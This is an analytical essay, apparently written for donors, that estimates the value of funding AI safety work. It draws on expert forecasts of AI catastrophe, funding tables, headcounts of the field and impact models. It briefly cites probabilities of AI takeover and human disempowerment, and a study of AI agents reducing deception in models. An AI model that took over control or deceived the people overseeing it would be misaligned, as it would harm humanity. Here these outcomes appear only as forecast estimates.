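Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for a world where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

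| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The tournament's experts had estimated a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100. The panels contain different people, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that expert concern has risen.

To get a single value of *P* from the table, a donor needs the probability of rapid progress. In an earlier round, the panel forecast that 23 percent of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. That figure is not the probability of rapid progress, because somebody could be certain that 23 percent will say so and also certain that they will be wrong. The institute first reported the figure as a probability and corrected it after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

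People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the researcher survey, and the median was in the 40 to 60 percent range. Both groups selected themselves, at least partly because they were already worried.

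### Extinction, takeover and "extremely bad" outcomes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that estimates of "doom" refer to different events. The main medians look like this when the event stands next to the number:

| Respondents | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.1% |
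| Domain experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The tournament's participants thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was four to six times as likely as extinction, so a modeller who treats the two as the same event introduces an error of that size. Estimates are much higher for less severe events. The 2026 panel's experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The superforecasters were more pessimistic on this question, at 70 percent.

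An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. One safety researcher recently put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35 percent, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would have a 25 percent chance of leading to extinction over the following three centuries. Together, these estimates imply about a 9 percent chance of extinction from such a takeover.

"Disempowerment" is even harder to define. Some of the summit's attendees would not count a future in which AI is in charge but human values survive, and one put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely. "Extremely bad" is open to even more interpretations, and a respondent might include a worldwide dictatorship run by humans. Most donation models need the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes some of these futures and not others,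 and no survey question matches it exactly.

The choice of average also matters. On the plain disempowerment question, the mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. A donor who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, but one who suspects that the highest answers are careless has a reason to prefer the median.

### When the size of the risk affects the choice

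If a donor is comparing AI safety with malaria nets, replacing the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for *P* with the summit's 25 percent makes AI safety look 66 times as valuable. A donor choosing between two groups that work on the same danger can ignore the disagreement, because *P* cancels.

A donor choosing among extinction risks needs only AI's share of the total, and the tournament's two groups were much closer on that share. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median chance of extinction from all causes at 6 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. Dividing each group's median for AI by its median for all causes gives AI about half of the risk for the experts and 38 percent for the superforecasters, although their absolute figures for AI differ eightfold. The 2026 panel's experts attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI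 if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

Within AI safety, the same kind of division matters when organisations address different dangers. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a model from May 2023, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, arrives by 2070. The modellers took the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, 26 percent, from public forecasts and a model of AI timelines. They then described 16 scenarios, which differ in competitive pressure, speed of progress, the number of leading AI systems and whether those systems are aligned with human wishes. For each, they guessed how often people would lose control of AI and how often humanity would recover:

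| | Loss of control | Other AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% |

The right-hand column includes nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely. A donor who cares only about permanent catastrophes would rate the two dangers about equally, while one who weighs all catastrophes equally would rate the right-hand column nearly twice as high. Halving the initial 26 percent would halve every cell and change neither comparison, so a donor can use the split even if very unsure about the total. The split itself is based on the modellers' guesses.

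The timing of the risk also matters. In the 2026 panel's rapid scenario, only about a tenth of the century's risk arises by 2030. On that forecast, a training programme whose graduates need three years to become useful loses little value from the delay. The loss may be larger than the forecast implies, though, because a catastrophe can become unavoidable years before it kills anyone. At the summit, people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards putting in fewer.

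### Guesses about tractability

Nobody has measured how much risk a doubling of safety work removes. One guess, 5 to 10 percent, comes from a 2022 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter was responding to an estimate based on a 10 percent chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen. Dividing that chance by the expected number of researchers, as the estimate did, gives an average, which overstates what the next researcher adds. The commenter proposed spreading the chance of success over successive doublings of work, and noted that 5 to 10 percent per doubling would give results similar to or slightly smaller than the original ones.

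The figure was an assumption to show how the method works. A 2026 career calculator still cites the comment and uses 5 percent as its default, so the two figures are the same guess. Its author admits making the number up for lack of anything better.

A donor can at least check what such a number implies. If each doubling of the field removes 5 percent of the remaining risk, a hundredfold increase removes 29 percent of it. At 10 percent per doubling, it removes half. A donor who finds half absurdly high should choose a lower figure, and one who thinks a hundredfold increase would nearly eliminate the risk should choose a higher one.

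The guesses also imply a cost for lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If total spending has reached $1 billion and *P* is 10 percent, the next 0.01 points cost about $14 million at 5 percent per doubling and about $7 million at 10 percent. If *P* is 0.38 percent, they cost about $430 million at 5 percent per doubling.

*Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) estimates tractability from its author's guesses that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world will spend $1 billion. A donation to research matters only if it brings spending up to the required amount, much as a vote matters only if it breaks a tie. This has some chance of happening despite the hundredfold shortfall, because both guesses could be wrong by large factors. The model favours policy work over research by about three to one. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raise that ratio above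 1,000, and it drops below one if alignment has close to an even chance of being solved without government intervention. The author had already decided to fund policy work and says that if the model had favoured research, they would have changed the inputs, within reasonable limits, to reverse the result.

Such swings are easy to produce, even with the same two guesses and the same starting level of spending, if the cost follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, doubling spending from $1 billion to $2 billion adds 2.2 percentage points to the chance of success. If it is a factor of about three, the doubling adds only 0.03 points. Tractability is about 70 times lower in the second case, although the best guess of the cost is the same. Few people know their own uncertainty well enough to choose between the two curves.

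Safety research could also do harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The calculator's author suggested a 90 percent chance that each doubling removes 10 percent of the risk and a 10 percent chance that it adds 10 percent. The expected reduction is then 8 percent, so a small chance of harm makes little difference unless the harm is much larger than the benefit. Alignment researchers seem fairly unconcerned about this danger. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* interprets their answers as a belief that AI companies are moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to speed them up much.

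Asking people which work deserves more money is easier than asking how much risk it removes. The summit's organisers asked attendees to choose up to three of 14 areas that should get significantly more investment. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while technical safety research came tenth, with votes from 15 percent. The votes don't measure how much risk work in each area would remove. One critic also noted that the organisers had invited people from a particular circle and had recommended memos on some of the same topics beforehand.

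### Trading one output against another

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, avoided *P* by asking for exchange rates. Readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, valued various outputs in units of one extra technical alignment researcher. Alexander asked them to imagine this researcher as a typical graduate of a training programme like MATS, not the last one admitted. He received 61 responses and dropped 11, mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension check.

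One of the items was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shares the respondent's values. The median answer made a researcher worth $125,000. Commenters worked out other ratios from the results, and together they give this price list:

| Output | Value in researchers | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical policy person | 0.7 | $88,000 |
| Technical alignment researcher | 1 | $125,000 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
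| Good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 | $1.9 million |
| Big AI company's safety orientation, 5 points better | 20 | $2.5 million |
| US AI policy, 5 points better | 65 | $8.1 million |

The last row drew the most criticism. One commenter found it absurd to equate a better policy in the country that can bind every leading AI company with 13 academics. Another replied that influential think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy the improvement. If so, the equation reflects the cost of policy change, and its value may be far higher. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* also defines the improvement loosely, as a shift in US policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of the outcomes the respondent thinks possible. Somebody who expects roughly the same policy whatever happens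 will therefore value the shift at almost nothing.

For other items, commenters could not tell whether an academic meant one year's work or a career, or whether "creating" a researcher included the years of education before the programme. One commenter said that people who fit the description of an exceptional researcher might differ 10,000-fold in impact. Alexander describes the estimates behind the $125,000 as wide-ranging and recommends the results only as a very rough starting point. Separating policy people from technical people, or giving more weight to experienced respondents, changed the results little. A commenter who analysed the raw data found that answers about policy, outreach and technical work formed sensible clusters, which suggests that people understood the questions but doesn't show that their answers were correct.

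Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, want exchange rates like these so that donors can see which organisations supply an output most cheaply. Suppose an explainer costs $100,000 to support and a researcher costs $150,000. If one explainer is worth two researchers, supporting the explainer is three times as cost-effective. The explainer would still be the better buy if the true rate were one to one, so a donor who trusts the rate only to within a factor of two could act on it. With that much uncertainty, an advantage of only 20 percent would be too small to act on.

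The survey's base unit shows how such a bargain can mislead. A commenter familiar with MATS said that adding one person to a class cost only a fourth or a fifth of $100,000, which made the programme look like an excellent buy. Another objected that the respondents had valued a typical graduate, while a donor pays for an additional one, who is probably weaker. The first commenter conceded that strictly ranking applicants might reduce the advantage to a factor of three or four, but thought the actual reduction was smaller because mentors use different criteria to choose students.

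Combining medians can also produce an exchange rate that few respondents would give. For example, three people might value an explainer at 1, 2 and 10 researchers, and an academic at 4, 12 and 5 researchers, respectively. The medians are 2 and 5, which makes an academic worth 2.5 explainers. But the three people's own rates are 4, 6 and 0.5, with a median of 4. Donors who want to compare academics with explainers would do better to ask respondents for that rate directly.

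The rates also go out of date. One commenter wondered whether journalists scored well because there were so few of them. Under logarithmic returns, if the number of AI journalists has doubled since 2024 while the number of researchers has stayed the same, the next journalist is worth 0.6 researchers instead of 1.2, and a donor using the old rate would wrongly choose the journalist.

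## Counts of researchers, money and funding gaps

A modeller who applies logarithmic returns needs to know the size of the field, but nobody keeps an official register. The most detailed count, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. According to the same source, the technical side has grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010, doubling roughly every three and a half years.

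### Who is in the count

The analyst who made the count found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their staff pages and publications, and guessed how many people at each worked full-time on safety. The count covers people at organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out others, such as a professor who spends half the week on alignment. It also missed several Chinese institutes at first. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at 18, while the list had 10. Other entries were too high. The list counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where an employee thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

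Safety staff at AI companies are even harder to count. The list had 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 in all. In early 2026 the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news reports and found 373 people in full-time safety work at those three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people who protect users' mental health. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI still called the estimates too low, but gave no figures. Replacing the 85 with 373 would raise the technical total to about 890. An extra researcher-year would then be worth a third less, wherever the researcher worked. That would not change how two research groups rank against each other, but it would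 make both look worse compared with a policy campaign.

The growth rate is less reliable than the headcount. It comes from a model in which every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The estimates of the field's past size are therefore too high, and the estimated growth is too slow. The same analyst had counted 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022. Comparing the two counts gives annual growth of 26 percent for technical staff and 71 percent for non-technical staff, but these rates are probably too high because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. One reader noticed that revisions kept raising the estimates for past years, and calculated that the true 2025 total might also be 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate.

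The only figure for 2026 is an extrapolation of the trend to about 1,400 people, made by a commenter on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). An employee of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, replied that this was probably too low. By another estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships during 2026. That is about twice the size of the entire field on the 2025 list, so either many fellows will not find jobs in the field or the field is growing much faster than 21 percent a year.

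### Work by AI agents

Headcount may also be getting worse as a measure of effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

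Suppose agents triple the output of 600 researchers, so the field does as much work in a year as 1,800 researchers did before. A newcomer with the same agents also does three times as much, which is still one six-hundredth of the total. Headcount therefore gives the right share as long as everyone has similar tools. But a company can give its researchers far more computing power than most nonprofits can afford, so a newcomer at a nonprofit may add much less than a six-hundredth. To allow for this, a modeller would have to count computing budgets as well as people.

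### One year's work or all of it

Using 600 as the total is a bigger mistake than any of these, because the formula divides by all the work done before AI arrives. If the technical side grew by 21 percent a year to reach 600 people, it has done roughly 3,000 researcher-years of work so far. If AI arrives in five years and growth continues, the total will be about 8,000. Dividing by 600 would therefore overstate the value of an extra researcher-year by a factor of about 13. A guess about tractability, such as that each doubling of work removes 5 percent of the risk, has to refer to the same total.

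That total should also include future work by AI agents. If agents do the equivalent of another 100,000 researcher-years before the deadline, a researcher-year today is only one part in 108,000. It could still be valuable if agents can't do the same work, or if it determines whether people can trust what the agents produce. In those cases, it would be wrong to add it to the agents' work as if the two were interchangeable.

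### Who gives how much

Money is easier to count because many funders publish their grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform that lets donors fund charitable projects directly, lists 13 funders. The version of 1 November gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | A staff member's forecast in May |
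| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A goal, with over 60 raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
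| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | A pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Money left by its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund |
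| Sum | about 570 | about 1,850 | |

Some of this money is counted twice. For instance, Coefficient has given BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. But the four funders that mainly pass on other people's money (Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) account for only $68 million of the 2026 sum. Even if all of that were counted twice, removing it would lower the sum by less than 4 percent.

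A more serious problem is that the 2026 column consists largely of plans. Coefficient's public lists showed $287 million in 2026 grants by October, but omitted three large awards it had announced: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Adding these brings the total to about $527 million, roughly half of the expected billion. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

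The totals also cover different causes. Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its causes, including animal welfare, and BlueDot also funds biosecurity work. The table leaves out some money. Astralis gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months but has no 2025 figure. A research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute had raised more than £27 million by February, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, but the fund has no row of its own. The table excludes what AI companies spend on safety research in-house.

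The total for 2026 is 3.3 times the total for 2025, partly because it includes funders that are new or have no earlier figure. The eight funders with a 2025 figure above zero expect to give $1.44 billion in 2026, 2.5 times their 2025 total.

### What the growth does to the next dollar

Using these yearly sums in the logarithmic formula would suggest that the next dollar lost 69 percent of its value in a year. As with researchers, the right total covers past and future spending. Manifund also keeps a database called Trace, which has recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007. Suppose that figure is complete and AI arrives in four years:

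| Spending over the next four years | Total by the deadline | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $0.57 billion a year | $5.8 billion | 100% |
| $1.85 billion for one year, then $0.57 billion | $7.1 billion | 82% |
| $1.85 billion a year | $10.9 billion | 53% |

One exceptional year matters little, but a lasting increase roughly halves the value of a gift.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Much of it will probably go to other causes, such as global health. But if AI safety organisations spend even a tenth of it before the deadline, the $10.9 billion becomes about $22 billion, and the value of the next dollar halves again.

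Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* summarises an argument by Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, that a dollar is worth more to a charity now if a lot of money will reach it next year. The simple model does not support this. Timing makes no difference in that model, so the expected windfall lowers the value of this year's dollar as much as next year's. Kaufman's conclusion holds if this year's money can buy something that next year's can't. For example, an organisation may run out of cash in February, or it may need a year's practice at managing 10 people before it can manage 50. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, so donors who can give before then have such an opportunity.

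### What a funding gap is

An organisation's funding gap can be much smaller than its fundraising target. Suppose a research group wants to raise $3 million for next year. It needs $1 million to pay its current staff, which its main funder is almost certain to provide. Another $1.2 million would pay for six researchers whom the group has already chosen and can supervise. The remaining $800,000 would open a second office that nobody has time to run. If other donors are going to give $500,000 towards the new researchers, the funding gap is $700,000, less than a quarter of the target.

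The funding gap can also be larger than the fundraising target if the organisation has asked only for what it expects to get. Julian Hazell (2026) writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that advising applicants to be more ambitious is a normal part of the job.

A donor who is unsure whether another funder would have filled the gap also has to count what that funder's money does elsewhere. Let *q* be the probability that another funder would have filled the gap, so *q* = 1 − *n*, where *n* is the term in the basic equation.

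Suppose $100,000 would directly do 10 units of good at a well-known training programme, where *q* is 0.8, and 7 units at an obscure research group, where *q* is 0.1. If the other funder would use the freed money for something worth 6 units, the gift to the programme is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6, or 6.8 units, and the gift to the group is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 6, or 6.9 units, which is almost the same. If the freed money would go unspent and do no good, the gift to the programme is worth 2.0 units and the gift to the group 6.3. How the other funder would use the freed money can therefore matter as much as *q*.

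When a donor funds a project that Coefficient would have funded, the money Coefficient saves may stay in the bank. Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker there, says that when Coefficient hires one grantmaker fewer than planned, the millions that person would have given out usually sit in an account for another year. But the donor may also save Coefficient the work of investigating the project, provided Coefficient hears about the gift in time. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $130,000 per working day. If a $100,000 gift saves two days of a grantmaker's time, Coefficient could use them to make $260,000 of other grants. An extra day may well achieve less than this average, but the estimate suggests that funding a project in place of an overworked funder can do good.

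The philanthropist Jaan Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other funders also gave $10 million. A gift that helps meet such a condition can be worth twice its face value, because it brings in another donor's money. Lightcone Commons now expects to grant about $45 million in the round, so the other funders have probably passed the threshold easily, in which case the last of them to join brought in none of Tallinn's money.

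### Why the large funders said no

A project that is still looking for money has often asked the large funders already. Their refusal may be a sign that it is weak, or even harmful. This problem is called adverse selection, meaning that the projects left for a small donor are worse on average than all those that applied to the large funders.

Suppose 100 projects apply to a large funder and half of them are good. The funder approves 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the weak ones. It rejects 10 good projects and 40 weak ones, so only a fifth of the rejected projects are good. If the funder lacks the staff to review some applications properly, half of those will still be good. A donor considering an unfunded project should therefore find out whether the funder evaluated it and, if so, why the funder declined.

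At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that might well have met the standard get rejected, or wait too long, because there weren't enough people to assess them. Other projects never get the chance to apply, because by Manifund's count only six of the 13 funders accept general applications, and those six account for about 8 percent of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient does, however, run open calls for particular kinds of work.

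Funders also have restrictions unrelated to a project's quality. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that political candidates and some partisan groups can't take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it partly because its parent organisation made it difficult to give grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. For projects like these, *q* may be low for reasons largely unrelated to how much good they would do.

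Scott Alexander put the puzzle to Muehlhauser directly. He named five organisations (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked how they could still need money if Coefficient had more than it could give away. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons why a good organisation may still have a gap, each of which has a different effect on the value of a donation:

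- The organisation wants to depend less on Coefficient. Money from anyone else then has extra value, because it also buys independence.
- The extra spending would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Here *q* is low and so is the direct effect.
- Coefficient made a grant recently and can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- The organisation is waiting in Coefficient's queue. In this case, as in the previous one, Coefficient may pay later, so the main thing a donor buys is speed.

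Muehlhauser also had private information that made some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees look less promising. A small donor can't see such information, so adverse selection remains a danger even when the large funders are short of staff.

### Applications and unmet demand

The platform grantmaking.ai gave out $1 million in its first round in the summer of 2026. When the round opened, Brooks (2026) explained in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* that three reviewers would award $5,000 to $50,000 to each successful project within about a month. According to Manifund, which houses the platform, the round drew 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,300. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications and screened out 143.

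If the 33 winners were all among the 91 endorsed projects, 58 endorsed projects missed out. At the average grant size of $30,300, they would need $1.8 million, about a thousandth of what funders expect to give to the whole field in 2026. Counting all 548 unsuccessful applications as a funding gap would give $16.6 million, about nine times as much. The $1.8 million estimate may be too high, since Lightcone Commons imports applications from the platform and may pay for some of the 58. It could also be too low, because the reviewers were working fast and may have overlooked good projects, and a round with a $50,000 limit can't measure the needs of an organisation that wants $5 million.

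The number of applications is a poor guide to unmet demand because applying takes little effort. One person can submit several proposals on the platform, and people can ask several funders to pay for the same work. Some applicants would go ahead without a grant, and others have projects that no informed donor would want to fund. For some, a small grant would make no difference. One volunteer commented that $5,000 would not help, but that enough money to leave a full-time job would.

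Acceptance rates are no better as a guide, because the same rate can occur whether or not money is scarce. The platform funded 5.7 percent of its applicants. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which covers a programme not limited to AI, reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6.4 percent. Good ideas there went unfunded because money was short, because of conflicts of interest, or because nobody could evaluate them thoroughly enough. Coefficient Giving funded 28 of 474 applicants, or 5.9 percent, in an open call for organisations that help people find high-impact careers, but it was not short of money. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) explains that it had planned to spend about $5 million and awarded $13 million after seeing the applications.

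### Money, people or evaluators

People in the field disagree about what it lacks most. Hazell thinks it is grant evaluators, and estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Each would then be responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million of the money expected in 2026. Hazell made the estimate in 20 minutes, and including managers and advisers raises it to between 70 and 90. Muehlhauser agrees that there is a shortage, and Brooks calls grantmaker capacity the field's biggest bottleneck. Their jobs may have biased their judgement, since Muehlhauser was advertising vacancies, Brooks was launching a product for donors, and Hazell was moving from one funder to another.

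The commenter who estimated 1,400 people in the field doubted that it has too few evaluators. With about 50 evaluators, there are 28 people per evaluator, or roughly three organisations of ten, and many of those people work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that much of the work consists of creating new organisations, which means identifying a need, finding a founder and helping the project start. The sceptic granted that this takes longer but was not persuaded overall, arguing that any number of evaluators will seem too small if the number of possible new organisations has no limit. The sceptic added that plenty of money and few evaluators could also mean that evaluators should do the direct work themselves.

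Alexander objected that the Survival and Flourishing Fund already moves millions of dollars with part-time evaluators who spend a month or two on the work. Muehlhauser answered that such evaluators only choose among the applications they receive, whereas most of the new staff on his team would develop strategy and recruit founders. Since then, the fund has recommended $63 million in its main round in September, after estimating $14 million to $28 million. Lightcone Commons, which also uses part-time evaluators, has reached about $45 million, compared with an expected $15 million to $25 million. These results support Alexander's point that quick evaluation can move a lot of money, but it is too early to know what the grants will achieve.

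Another view is that the main shortage is of good projects. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient, agreed that it had too few evaluators. But when the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent technical projects that were ready for funding. In September 2026 Coefficient began offering founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million to start and expand AI safety organisations, which suggests that too few good ones were already seeking funding. According to a reply under Brooks's announcement of the grantmaking.ai round, there was also more funding than great applicants, although most of the review was still to come.

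The case that money is the scarce input is strongest for particular funders at particular times. As an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, Zvi struggled to find worthy applicants, but by 2025 many strong applicants were outgrowing what the fund could support. Its grants nearly doubled in 2026.

An organisation needs staff, money and someone willing to approve a grant. A donation helps only if money is what it lacks. A donor can test this by asking whether the organisation has candidates ready to start and what is stopping it from hiring them. Donors who investigate a project themselves supply evaluation as well as money. Their evaluation is most useful for small projects, because checking a $20,000 grant can take a large funder nearly as long as checking a much bigger one.

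Money could also become scarce again. Chen, the founder of Manifund, asks how likely it is that the value or revenue of the leading AI companies will drop by something like 80 percent within two years. A commenter on a draft asked Claude, which put the chance at 10 percent, but the commenter would have guessed higher. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also have a lot invested in AI. After a crash, organisations that had expanded on 2026 grants would all be looking for new donors at once, and *q* would fall for all of them. Donors who think this is likely have a reason to hold some money back. But a crash would probably also mean slower AI progress, and another commenter suggested that safety funding would then be worth much less.

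## Calculations of impact per researcher and per dollar

Several people have estimated the impact of AI safety work by combining a probability of catastrophe, a guess about tractability and a count of researchers. Most of them were choosing a career, so they estimated the impact of one additional researcher, which a donor has to convert into impact per dollar. A convenient unit of impact is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 lives in expectation.

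### Three guesses

Cotton-Barratt made the 2015 online calculator with Daniel Dewey. The user enters the existential risk from AI (allowing for all the safety work that others will do), the size of the research community by the time dangerous systems arrive, and the share of bad outcomes that a community twice as large would avert. In outline:

> chance that one more person averts catastrophe ≈ risk × share averted by doubling ÷ size of the community

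With a risk of 10 percent, a community of 10,000 and a share of 5 percent, the chance is about one in two million, or half a microdoom.

Cotton-Barratt and Dewey expected such answers to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. One reader complained of now being confused about two numbers instead of one. Another thought the final size of the community was the wrong thing to count, because early work is worth more per person and adding people can't always make work go faster. One of the makers replied that the final size was only a convenient proxy, and guessed that using it caused less than a tenfold error.

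They also proposed a benchmark of one in 10 billion for a person's chance of averting catastrophe. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they seem to have a lot of influence over the future, so somebody whose chance is much lower than the benchmark can probably find a better use for their share of that influence. The chance in the example above is 5,000 times the benchmark. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a donor with $100,000 to give already has far more influence than the average person, and the alternatives are usually other AI safety organisations that also exceed the benchmark easily.

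### A model that did not decide the grant

The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer research group, spent the first five months of 2017 deciding where to give £10,000. One of its four final models covered the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. The group estimated that a MIRI researcher costs about $1.8 million over a career (range $1 million to $3 million). According to one later comparison, the model implied that AI safety research was more cost-effective than global poverty programmes, even counting only the benefits to people now alive.

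The money went to the careers charity 80,000 Hours rather than MIRI. A commenter on *Four quantitative models aggregation and final decision* thought the reason was the group's prior, its belief about charities before it looked at any model. In the commenter's view, the group doubted that any organisation could do as much good as the MIRI model implied, and the estimate was too uncertain to change its mind.

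Accounting for uncertainty can change estimates drastically. Suppose a donor expects a charity to do 1 unit of good per pound, give or take 2. Models then estimate 100 units for one charity, give or take 100, and 5 units for another, give or take 1. If all these beliefs follow bell curves, the donor should average the prior expectation with each model's estimate, weighting each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty. The first charity ends up at 1.04 units per pound and the second at 4.2.

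The commenter found this implausible. Hearing for the first time that the whole future may be at stake should change a person's prior, making them more willing to believe that some charities do enormous good. A bell curve makes that belief nearly impossible, because in this example it almost completely rules out a value of 100 before any evidence arrives. A prior with a longer tail would favour the uncertain charity more. The donor's choice of prior can matter more than anything in the model of the charity.

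In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, Sittler and Jacob L call the four models extremely speculative but consider them the group's most useful research. The two organisers chose the shortlist partly on hunches, after much of the team had lost interest. They put in about 800 hours, or one hour for every £12.50 they gave away. A donor with a similar sum would do better to adapt an existing model than to build one.

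### The average researcher and the next one

Jordan Taylor published *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* in 2022, with a spreadsheet that lets readers enter their own opinions. In one step, Taylor divided a 10 percent chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster by the expected number of those researchers. Taylor concluded that safety work would look unimportant only to someone with a rather specific set of confident beliefs. Much of the enormous value came from counting future generations, and one commenter pointed out that counting them would also multiply the value of work on biosecurity or AI policy.

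Carl Shulman, a longtime existential risk researcher, proposed the reduction of 5 to 10 percent per doubling in a comment replying to Taylor. He wrote it because the division gives the average effect rather than the marginal effect. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, so the second 500 people add less than the first.

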